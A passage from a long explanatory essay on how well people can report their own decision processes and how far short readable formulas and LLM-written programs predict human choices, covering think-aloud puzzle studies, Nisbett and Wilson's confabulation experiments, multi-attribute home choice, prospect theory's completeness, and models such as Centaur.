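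The players decided for themselves when to set a subgoal, and they may have done it mainly when they already had a useful factor, so the results don't show that people should work backwards more often. The patterns were also weaker or not significant when Wurgaft and colleagues used two other language models as coders, though those models made many more errors.

A subgoal that someone mentions unprompted is still fairly good evidence about their thinking. Ericsson and Simon contrast it with a "yes" to "did you use X as a subgoal?", which a person could give without remembering what they did. It is harder to see why someone would say "now I need a 6" in the middle of a puzzle unless they were looking for a 6.

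### Why 4 × 6?

Suppose a player with 4, 7, 8 and 8 says: "Four sixes are 24. I've got a 4, so I need a 6. Seven minus one is six, and eight over eight is one." The steps, in order, are:

- 24 = 4 × 6, and there is a 4, so make 6 from 7, 8 and 8.
- 6 = 7 − 1, and there is a 7, so make 1 from 8 and 8.
- 1 = 8 / 8.

The answer is therefore 4 × (7 − 8/8). This is about as good as a report of thinking can be, because the player gave it while working, each step follows from the one before, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The report also suggests a general procedure of picking one number, working out what the others would have to make, and repeating with those.

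But the player doesn't explain in the report why they started with 4 × 6. They could have started with 3 × 8 instead, using one 8 and making the 3 from the other numbers, as 4 + 7 − 8. That also works, and it doesn't need division. Or they could have noticed that 8 × (7 − 4) is 24 and spent a minute trying to use the spare 8.

If someone asks why they thought of 4 × 6, the player will probably say that it just came to them, or that they saw the 4. The second answer may be right, but it doesn't explain why they focused on the 4 rather than one of the two 8s. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, people retrieve "four sixes are 24" in a single step, like 3 + 4 = 7, so there is nothing further to report. The player might have seen 4 × 6 in the previous puzzle without connecting the two. In an experiment by Norman Maier, which Ericsson and Simon discuss, people received a hint while working on a problem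 involving a pendulum. Those who said the solution had come to them in a single step didn't recall the hint, while everyone who described several steps did.

A programmer doesn't need the missing explanation. "Try each pair of factors in turn" is a readable instruction, and 24 has only four pairs. A program that followed it would find both 4 × 6 and 3 × 8 on this puzzle. It wouldn't predict which of them this player would think of first, but that matters only for the process question, as does a pupil's choice of repair in subtraction.

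The missing explanation would matter more in a task where nobody can list the candidates. Simon and Newell give the example of someone who wants to arrange a knockout tennis tournament for 109 players with as few matches as possible. That person could start comparing the enormous number of possible draws. Or they could notice that each match eliminates one player and that 108 players have to be eliminated, so every draw needs 108 matches. The justification takes one sentence, but it gives no procedure for coming up with the idea of counting the losers.

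Simon and Newell admitted that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" about how people arrive at such a way of seeing a problem. Their theory described how people search once they have a way of seeing it. They rejected the objection that finding this view is the only real problem solving, since people who have solved one letter puzzle still find the next one hard. That seems right for the Game of 24 too, where everybody knows from the start that they must combine numbers, yet about half the attempts fail.

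### Thoughts that don't fit, and silence

The search graphs are based on the assumption that people solve these puzzles by moving between sets of numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that some remarks don't fit, such as "There has to be some multiplication here." This remark names no numbers and leads to no new set, but it could rule out half of what the player was about to try. Waterman and Newell had the same problem in 1971, when their program couldn't handle Subject 3's remark that "it doesn't matter anywhere what the L's are equal to". In both cases the person was thinking about the puzzle as a whole, which the researchers' notation for individual steps couldn't represent. A richer notation could include such remarks, but researchers would have to decide in advance which kinds of thought it should cover.

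Silence is harder to deal with, and researchers usually try to prevent it. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), for example, they prompted students working on chemistry problems after five seconds without speech. But a prompt can only bring out what the person is able to say. Ericsson and Simon found that people tend to go quiet when the mental load is heavy, and that they have nothing to report when the answer comes by recognition. A quiet player may therefore be thinking hard, recognizing an answer with little effort, or no longer thinking about the puzzle.

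This limits what we can conclude from the division result. "Never tried division" means that the player didn't mention division, or that the coder missed it. Someone who saw within half a second that 8 and 7 don't divide evenly and moved on would look the same in the graph as someone who never thought of division. The low success rate on those puzzles shows that people find them hard, but not whether they quickly rejected division or never considered it.

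The graphs also describe only the thinking of people who said something relevant aloud. Nearly one recording in five contained nothing relevant, and the researchers had to leave those out. Some of the people in those recordings may have been distracted, but others may have solved their puzzles in silence.

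## Choosing a home: what people report and what they did

Players of the Game of 24 can check an answer with arithmetic, however they found it. A preference for one flat over another can't be checked that way, so anyone who wants to know how a person chose usually asks them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that the replies are mostly guesses, because people can seldom observe how they reach a judgement and instead work out a plausible reason afterwards.

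### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

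Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people with the smell of the clothes. They weren't sure what caused it. Perhaps people looked from left to right and, as shoppers often do, held off choosing until they had seen everything.

They attributed the denials to people's theories about what causes what. Knit and sheerness are plausible reasons for liking stockings, but position isn't. Likewise, someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people may just have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, then checked that their "six worst enemies" weren't there. On this account, people get their reasons right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. But they arrive at correct reports the same way they arrive at confabulated ones, and both feel like introspection.

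In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to say "Tide" when the researchers later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

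That may well have been partly true. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their cues may have been only one cause among several, and that people may often have been right to think something else mattered more. They also concede that some may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. So we can't tell from these studies how often people are wrong about their everyday choices.

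Smith and Miller published a critical reply in 1978. One of their objections, as summarised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), is that Nisbett and Wilson compared what individuals said with effects measured across groups, which can't show what any particular person knew. Suppose 40 out of 100 shoppers choose the right-hand pair and 10 choose the left-hand pair. If position had no effect, about 25 would have chosen each of the four pairs. Position may therefore have changed the choices of only 15 of the 40, and nobody can tell which 15. The other 25 may be right to deny that position influenced them, but if virtually all 40 deny it, some are probably wrong.

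*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on different grounds that position is a cause of the decision and not part of the process of deciding. A shopper might know that they compared the pairs and chose the last one without knowing why it appealed to them. This may be enough to defend introspection, but the shopper's account would still leave out something that helped determine the choice.

Whether the omission matters depends on what the account is for. A program that judged stockings by knit and sheerness, as the shoppers believed they did, would correctly rate the four pairs equal, but it would fail to imitate the shoppers.

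### What an observer can guess

Nisbett and Wilson's second argument was that if people can observe their own thinking, they should know more about it than somebody who has only heard a description of the situation. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The file varied between readers, so the applicant might be attractive, have superb academic credentials, have been in a serious car accident, or have spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Some readers also expected to meet her.

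The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how each of these five factors had influenced each judgement. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered only general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked that person.

Nisbett and Bellows compared the versions to calculate each factor's actual effect. For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship, and the observers' predictions correlated at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about equally badly. Across the four judgements, the readers' reports and the observers' predictions correlated with each other at between 0.77 and 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson concluded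 that both groups had relied on the same theories about what influences people.

These correlations are between group averages, so they have the same weakness as the stocking experiment. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less. The average effect is zero, so a reader who correctly says the coffee made her like the applicant more counts as mistaken. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes.

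Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, also objected to the comparison with observers. Agreement with an observer doesn't show that a person is guessing. If a stranger hits someone, the victim knows why they dislike the stranger, even though anybody watching could have predicted the dislike. If people know more than an observer, that is good evidence that they have some access of their own, but if they know no more, they may still have it.

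Smith and Miller thought it would be more productive to ask when people have access to their thinking. Kellogg's *When Can We Introspect Accurately About Mental Processes?* (1982) offered one answer from studies of how people learn new concepts. People's reports were accurate when the task led them to test hypotheses deliberately, but not when they learned by automatically tracking how often things occurred. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what passes through their working memory.

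### Reasons for choosing the other face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show when individuals give false reasons. They showed people two faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one and asked the person to explain the choice. Many people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

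The researchers had a record of each person's choice, so they didn't need to infer anything from a group average. Suppose somebody picks a woman with short hair and then, looking at the photograph they rejected, says they liked the long hair. Long hair can't have attracted them to the woman they picked, and a program that followed their stated reason would get their choice wrong.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that the effect was real, which counts against the possibility that people noticed the swap and were too polite to mention it. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared the language people used to explain swapped and unswapped choices, and found few systematic differences, according to Šekrst and Geld. A listener therefore can't rely on the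 fluency of an explanation to tell whether it is true.

Choice blindness shows that people can make up reasons for a choice they never made, but not that they do so when nobody has deceived them about what they chose. If the similarity between true and false explanations means that people make up both, then introspection contributes nothing. But someone who remembers their reasons might also make up new ones when the evidence in front of them contradicts the memory. Šekrst and Geld describe a later experiment by Rebouillat and colleagues in which misleading feedback had more influence when people's internal evidence about their decision was weak. This suggests that people combine what they remember with what they see.

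### A hundred choices between two homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured how individuals choose without misleading them. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described each pair of homes on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before answering, so that they would read the table. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but didn't tell them they would have to report on it.

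With so many choices, the researchers could work out each person's *weights*, or how much each attribute counted for that person. They also looked for the method the person used to turn those weights into a choice. The classical method is a weighted sum. It multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where w₁ is the weight on the first attribute and x₁ is the home's score on it. Morris and colleagues also considered three heuristics that make this easier:

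- Use a single attribute and ignore the rest.
- Treat every attribute that matters as equally important.
- Look only at which home is better on each attribute, not by how much.

The first two can't usefully be combined, but either can be combined with the third. This gives six methods, including the weighted sum.

A smaller example with three attributes shows how the method can change the choice. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.6, kitchen quality 0.25 and quiet 0.15. Home A scores 6 for size, 9 for its kitchen and 9 for quiet. Home B scores 7, 3 and 4. The weighted sum for A is 0.6 × 6 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.15 × 9 = 7.2, and for B it is 0.6 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 = 5.55. Someone who uses the weighted sum therefore picks A, but someone who compares only size picks B.

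| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 7.2 | 5.55 | A |
| Size only ("largest wins") | 6 | 7 | B |
| Equal weights | 24 | 14 | A |
| Weighted count of which home is better | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Equal count of which home is better | 2 | 1 | A |
| Whether the home is larger, and nothing else | 0 | 1 | B |

The weighted sum and the weighted count use the same weights but pick different homes. In the count, B gets the whole 0.6 for being slightly larger and no penalty for having a much worse kitchen. So someone who knows their weights perfectly may still be unable to say how they chose.

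One choice can't distinguish all six methods, since three lead to A and three lead to B. If B's score for size were 10 instead of 7, the weighted sum would switch to B, by 7.35 to 7.2, while equal weights would still favor A, by 24 to 17. Choices between enough pairs like these can separate the methods.

People aren't perfectly consistent, so Morris and colleagues assumed that the home with the higher value usually wins, but not always. They used a standard formula, which for two homes is

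P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))).

The higher β is, the more reliably the person picks the home with the higher value. In the example, with β = 1, the weighted sum gives A an 84% chance of being chosen. The two rules that look only at size differ in how predictable they make the choice. Under "largest wins", the choice is more predictable when the difference in size is bigger, while under the last rule in the table it is equally predictable whether the difference is big or small.

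For each person, the researchers found the weights that best fitted the 100 choices under each method, then calculated how probable each method was. The calculation penalised more flexible methods because they can fit almost any set of choices. The researchers tested it on artificial choosers whose methods they knew, and it identified the right heuristics more than 80% of the time. Only 40% of the human participants used the full weighted sum.

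### How accurate the reports were

After the choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones that had mattered and picked the most important. They also read a description of each heuristic and rated how well it described what they had done. The researchers ran the experiment twice with homes, once with the same pairs for everyone and once with new pairs for each person. They ran it a third time with real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

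| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named the best-fitting method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The correlations for homes are very high, and they fall only slightly without the participants who used just one attribute. These people, about half of the participants in those two experiments, could score a perfect 1 by saying which attribute they used. Participants might also have done well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored, so Morris and colleagues calculated the correlations using only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes. The correlations were still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, but only 0.42 for films.

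People knew less about their method. Guessing would have been right one time in six, and they were right two to three times as often. More than half still got at least one heuristic wrong. Some of these apparent errors may come from the model, which didn't always identify the right method even for artificial choosers and assumed that people kept the same weights and method for all 100 choices.

The accuracy of people's reports ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tried to predict it from measures such as attention, reasoning ability, experience with similar choices and people's ratings of their own capacity for introspection, but none had a strong or consistent relationship with accuracy. People who feel they know their own minds well therefore don't necessarily report more accurately how they chose.

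Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison with observers that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Each observer was a new participant who watched all 100 choices of one original participant, then reported that person's weights and method. Unlike the original participants, the observers were paid a bonus that rose with their accuracy. Their average correlation was still lower than the original participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The original participants were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method.

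This is a harder test than the one Nisbett and Bellows used, because the observers saw the choices themselves. The observers could infer a fair amount from the choices, but the choosers knew more. They may have remembered their thinking, or they may have known other things about themselves, such as that they have always hated small rooms. Morris and colleagues think such self-knowledge is unlikely to account for the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background.

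Nisbett and Wilson might say that even the first explanation doesn't involve observing a mental process. They accepted that people know what they were paying attention to, and someone who remembers looking only at the size column can infer how they chose. But either source is good enough for writing a procedure, as long as the person names the right attribute.

The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, the highest guess. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The specialists were much better at predicting how many people would name the right method, with an average guess of 36%.

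Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted the design for two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They trained the models to imitate the choices of 100 imaginary agents, each with random weights on five attributes, but never showed them the weights. The models' reports of how heavily they weighed each attribute correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from their choices. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Practice at reporting weights raised them to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether this is introspection, since learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught the models to describe themselves that way. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, likewise note that the models may be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring a decision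 as they make it. They think that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states, and that accurate reports alone can't show that it does.

### What the table leaves out

The experiments with homes and stockings are compatible because they concern different influences. Morris and colleagues asked people only about attributes shown to them in a table. Their models had no term for whether a home was on the left or the right, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. A person could know exactly how much size mattered to them and still not notice that they slightly favoured whatever was on the right.

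Real homes don't come with scores. Someone visiting a flat has to judge how good the kitchen is, perhaps from the light, the smell and the state of the cupboards, before giving it any weight. In a procedure for choosing a home, "rate the kitchen" is a primitive step, one the procedure doesn't break down further, like "read the address" in a procedure for sorting mail. Morris and colleagues expect that people may be less aware of what influences their choices when the influences aren't set out so explicitly. Social choices may be even harder to report accurately, because people have reasons not to notice or admit their biases.

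Within these limits, the results support Skalse's view. Each of the six methods is a short, readable procedure, and most people could supply fairly accurate weights for it. Psychologists use similar formulas for choices between gambles. But a program built from what a person says also needs the right method. In the example, using the wrong method leads to the wrong choice of home.

The participants also had help describing their method. The researchers had written descriptions such as "I only looked at which home was better on each attribute", so participants only had to recognise their method, which is easier than describing it themselves. Before showing them the descriptions, Morris and colleagues asked participants to explain in their own words how they had chosen, but left those answers out of the analysis. They suggest that later studies could have people think aloud while choosing,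 as the players of the Game of 24 did. The results mostly show how well people can pick out and rate their reasons when someone else has listed the possibilities. An interviewer could write a program this way, but would need to know beforehand which attributes and methods to offer.

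## Choosing between gambles: how much behaviour a short formula predicts

Skalse expects a task to be mostly interpretable if people can explain how they do it. Economists can quantify "mostly" for formulas meant to predict what people will do. Gambles suit this method well because an experimenter can state every prize and its probability in advance.

A readable program that gambles well is easy to write. For each gamble, it multiplies each prize by its chance and adds up the results to get the *expected value*, then picks the gamble with the higher one. Nobody can expect to win more money from the same choices, so if the task is to win money, the answer to the existence question is yes. It is harder to write a program that chooses as people do, because they often turn down the gamble with the higher expected value, sometimes for good reasons, such as having rent to pay.

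### The share of what anyone could predict

A model that is right 55% of the time about whether a share price will rise is remarkably good. A model that is right 55% of the time about where the Earth is heading is terrible. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this contrast to show that a theory's error means little by itself. They compare it with the error of a naive guess and the error of the best possible predictor that has the same information. A theory's *completeness* is the share of the achievable improvement that it delivers:

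completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best possible error).

Suppose the naive guess has an error of 0.25, the theory 0.12 and the best predictor 0.10. The theory removes 0.13 of the 0.15 that any rule could remove, so it is 87% complete. The other 0.10 doesn't count against the theory, because no rule could remove that error without more information.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error with a lookup table. For each question, the table records the average of people's answers and uses it to predict what new people will answer. A table like this was hopeless for images of handwritten digits, but an experiment with 50 questions needs only 50 rows.

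### Prospect theory on fifty lotteries

They applied the measure to an earlier experiment in which 179 students in Zurich evaluated lotteries with two possible outcomes. For each lottery, the students reported the sure amount that was worth as much to them. Half the lotteries involved gains and half losses. The naive guess was that people would name the lottery's expected value.

*Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, changes both parts of the expected-value calculation. A *value function* v replaces each amount of money with how much it matters to the person. A *weighting function* w replaces each chance with the weight it gets in the decision. For a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and otherwise z₂, the version that Fudenberg and colleagues tested predicts an answer of

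w(p) · v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) · v(z₂),

where v(z) = z^α for gains, v(z) = −(−z)^β for losses, and

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

The researchers choose the four numbers α, β, γ and δ to fit people's answers. If γ is below 1, small chances get too much weight compared with large ones, and δ raises or lowers all the weights together.

The best fit had α = 1.024, γ = 0.525 and δ = 0.5. This gives a 5% chance of winning 100 francs a weight of 9.6%, and the formula predicts that people will value it at about 11 francs instead of its average payoff of 5. A 95% chance gets a weight of only 70%, and the predicted value is about 78 francs instead of 95. The value function is almost a straight line, so the weights account for nearly all of the difference between the predictions and the average payoffs. Prospect theory also includes *loss aversion*, the idea that losing an amount hurts more than winning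 it pleases, but these lotteries couldn't test for it because none of them mixed gains with losses.

| | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value (naive guess) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

*Expected utility*, the older theory in the table, treats the value of money as nonlinear but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Prospect theory achieves almost all of the available improvement with a two-line formula, which seems to strongly support Skalse's view.

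However, a theory can be 95% complete and still make large errors. After taking square roots, the typical error falls from about 10.2 to 8.2 with the formula, and only to 8.1 with the lookup table. The errors stay large because people disagree about what a lottery is worth, while the formula and the table both give everyone the same prediction. The 95% therefore measures how well the formula predicts the average student. To imitate one particular student, a program would need that student's own numbers.

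The figure also depends on the task. Fudenberg and colleagues had people make up strings of eight coin flips that were supposed to look random, then tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. The best theory they tested, which assumes that people switch between heads and tails too often, was only 24% complete, so it missed most of the predictable pattern in the strings.

### How much of the score is flexibility

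A formula with adjustable numbers might score well because it can fit almost anything. To check this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generated 100 sets of random answers to the lotteries with gains. They required only that each answer stay between the two prizes and that better prizes or better chances never make a lottery worth less. Prospect theory was 71% complete on average for the invented answers, compared with 95% for the real ones. When the researchers fixed α at 1 and fitted only the weighting function, completeness fell from 95% to 91% on the real answers and from 71% to 51% on the invented ones. The simpler version is therefore a better description of people, since its success owes less to flexibility.

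Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead tested how well the theory predicts the new answers without being fitted to them. Using parameter values from the range that earlier studies suggest, Einsiedler found that prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness on the gains lotteries. So a programmer who knew the literature but had no data on these students could write a formula about two-thirds as complete as the fitted one, which is impressive for a rule written in advance.

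### Nearly ten thousand gambles

Fifty lotteries cover only a small part of the gambles people might face. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. They trained neural networks under different constraints. One network could learn only the shape of the value function, as in expected utility. Another could also learn the weighting function, as in prospect theory. The least constrained network took in all the information about both gambles and could combine it in any way.

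The networks' value and weighting functions looked much like the ones theorists had devised by hand, but predicted choices slightly better. The free network predicted better still, mainly because the value it gave one gamble could depend on the other gamble on offer, whereas expected utility and prospect theory value each gamble separately.

Peterson and colleagues used this finding to build a more readable theory, which they call a *mixture of theories*. It has two value functions, one of which shows loss aversion, and two weighting functions, one of which exaggerates small chances. For each pair of gambles, it blends the two value functions and blends the two weighting functions. If one gamble is better than the other whatever happens, it instead uses a fixed probability that people will pick the worse one.

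The second column below gives the share of pairs on which each model favoured the same gamble as most people. The other two columns give rough completeness scores calculated from these shares. Both use the free network as the best predictor, but each has a different naive baseline.

| | Agrees with most people | Completeness, compared with a coin toss | Completeness, compared with expected utility |
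|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% | 90% | 0% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% | 93% | 27% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% | 98% | 81% |
| Free network | 84.81% | 100% | 100% |

Prospect theory is 93% or 27% complete, depending on the baseline. Both figures are correct, so anyone who claims that a formula captures "most" of people's behaviour needs to state the baseline. The mixture does well against either baseline.

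The mixture isn't fully readable, though. A reader can see what each of its four curves does, but two more neural networks control the blend. "Choose the right blend" is a primitive step, like "choose a repair" in subtraction. Peterson and colleagues could partly describe this step, since the largest and smallest outcomes and the spread between outcomes predicted well which value function the model used.

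With as little data as earlier experiments had, theories written by people predicted better than the networks, which did better only when they had thousands of pairs of gambles to learn from. Peterson and colleagues suspect that psychological theories have stayed simple partly because the data sets were small. If that is right, short formulas have succeeded partly because nobody had enough data to show what they miss.

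### Programs written by language models

Skalse thought labour was a bigger obstacle to readable programs than performance, and psychologists can now hand much of that labour to LLMs. In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) gave an LLM a description of an experiment and some participants' choices, and asked for three short programs that might explain them. Ordinary software fitted each program's adjustable numbers to other participants' choices and scored the program, penalising every extra number. The researchers then showed the LLM the best program so far and asked it to try again, for ten rounds. The programs matched or beat the best published models in all four areas tested: decisions, learning, planning and memory.

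The decision task was close to the choice between homes. Participants compared two options on four features, each with a stated reliability. The best published model needed four fitted weights. The LLM's program used the stated reliabilities and multiplied each successive feature by one more factor of a single number d:

V = r₁x₁ + d·r₂x₂ + d²·r₃x₃ + d³·r₄x₄.

Here x₁ is an option's score on the first feature and r₁ is that feature's reliability. If d is 1, the formula is the weighted sum. If d is close to 0, only the first feature counts. If the features run from most to least reliable, a d slightly above 1 can make them count about equally. So changing d can switch the program between three of the methods people might use to choose a home.

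In this method, the LLM writes both the program and the code that calculates how probable the program makes people's choices. A mistake in that code can give even a readable program an excellent but incorrect score. A later comparison in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore includes only runs whose final program passed a set of validity checks.

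Other researchers have LLMs edit programs over many generations, keeping the ones that predict best. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to beat the best handwritten models of how three species learn from rewards. But *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), a related study of rats, found that a simple neural network predicted significantly better than its programs.

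Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) closed most of this gap in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. Across five data sets on humans, rats, flies and monkeys, their best-fitting programs predicted behaviour about as well as neural networks. These programs were long and repetitive, and by a standard estimate, a programmer would need 12.7 times as much effort to understand them as to understand the handwritten models.

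The researchers then had the LLM simplify the programs, allowing different amounts of loss in accuracy. The researchers could easily understand the simplest versions, which took a tenth of the effort of the best-fitting programs. The most accurate of the simplified versions took 30% of the effort, and the researchers often couldn't fully understand them. Almost all the programs, simple or complex, still predicted better than the handwritten models.

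This is good evidence for Skalse, since it shows that readable programs can be better than the ones experts had written. It also shows that the last bit of accuracy requires much longer programs. In the one human data set, where people repeatedly chose between four keys to earn points, the long programs closed most of the gap between the handwritten model and the network. They still predicted slightly worse than the network, and they were so long that hardly anyone would want to read them.

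### Centaur

Binz and colleagues took the opposite approach in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained an LLM on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychological experiments, and called the result Centaur. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that the model predicts people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, and values the dataset, but doubts that the model contributes to a theory of the mind in the way Binz and colleagues suggest.

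In the Science article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers, one of the critics, said that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, when people commonly manage about seven, and could give reaction times of one millisecond. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed crucial task information from Centaur's instructions, and it still generally predicted better than the cognitive models. Centaur may therefore rely partly on patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a habit of repeating themselves, and not on what they were told to do.

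Rmus and colleagues compared their short programs with Centaur, which they used as a stand-in for the best possible predictor. The programs predicted behaviour better than Centaur on learning and memory, and did not differ significantly from it on decisions and planning. Rmus and colleagues concluded that their programs captured most of what anyone could explain. But a short program had about half of Centaur's error on the learning task, so Centaur can't be the best possible predictor there, and we don't know how much of the explainable behaviour on that task the programs capture.

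### Different programs, same choices

Even a formula that predicted every choice correctly wouldn't show how people make those choices. Suppose gamble A offers a 40% chance of £50 and gamble B a 50% chance of £30. Ann works out what each gamble is worth on average, gets £20 for A and £15 for B, and picks A. Bob compares the prizes and the chances without working out what either gamble is worth. A's prize is 5/3 as big as B's and its chance is 4/5 as big, so he multiplies these to get 4/3 and picks A because the result is more than 1.

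Ann and Bob will agree on every pair of gambles of this kind because their calculations are algebraically equivalent, so no number of these choices could show which method someone uses. Bowers made a similar point about Centaur by comparing an analogue and a digital clock, which can show the same time though they work differently inside. But if Ann and Bob think aloud, Ann will probably mention the 20 and the 15.

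In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's words help find the right program. They asked 72 people to talk through their reasoning before each of 19 choices between gambles. Using Rmus and colleagues' method, an LLM wrote programs for each person from their choices alone, and then from their choices and words together. The researchers left ten of the choices out of the LLM's prompt and scored the programs on those.

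The programs predicted better with the words for 43 of the 72 people (59.7%), and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The researchers sorted the programs into classes by structure. Some combined each gamble's prizes and chances into a value and then compared the values, some centred on an explicit difference between the two gambles, and some applied if-then rules. For 50 people (69.4%), the best program with the words belonged to a different class from the best program without them.

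Thinking aloud changes people's performance little, as the Game of 24 showed, so their words are a sensible place to look for their method. The better predictions suggest that the words contained useful information. But the ten choices used to test the predictions had also helped to select the winning programs, so the test wasn't fully independent. This was equally true with and without the words.

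The change of class is harder to interpret. An LLM can write quite different programs for the same problem, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often the class changed between repeated runs on the same information. If it changed often, much of the 69.4% may have nothing to do with what people said. Some changes may also make no difference to the predictions. A program that picks the higher of two values makes the same choices as one that subtracts them and checks the sign, as long as both use the same values.

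### From gambles to a job offer

Like the homes in the table, these gambles come with everything written down. A nurse deciding whether to leave her hospital for a new clinic has to work out what could go wrong and how likely it is, and perhaps think of options nobody has offered her, such as asking the hospital for better shifts. She couldn't use prospect theory until she had done that.

Nobody could easily measure the theory's completeness for her decision either. Fudenberg and colleagues could estimate what the best predictor would achieve because the students in Zurich gave about 178 answers to each lottery. No one has 178 answers from people in this nurse's position, with her colleagues, her savings and her doubts about the clinic. Without such answers, researchers can count how often a formula predicts these decisions correctly, but they can't tell whether its mistakes come from a pattern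 it misses or from decisions nobody could have predicted.

Choices in the laboratory tasks may also be unusually easy to predict. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with only one to four units often predicted choices in learning experiments better than classical models did. If such small networks are enough, success on these tasks is weak evidence that a short program could reproduce how the nurse thinks about her job.

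## Sexing chicks: a skill its experts could not describe

Male and female day-old chicks look almost exactly alike, and the obvious signs of sex take about a month to appear. Egg producers want to separate them sooner, because males eat feed, lay no eggs and crowd the females. Professional *chick sexers* do the job by hand. They pick up a chick, press open the vent under its tail, and examine a pinhead-sized bump, which they call the *bead*, for about half a second.

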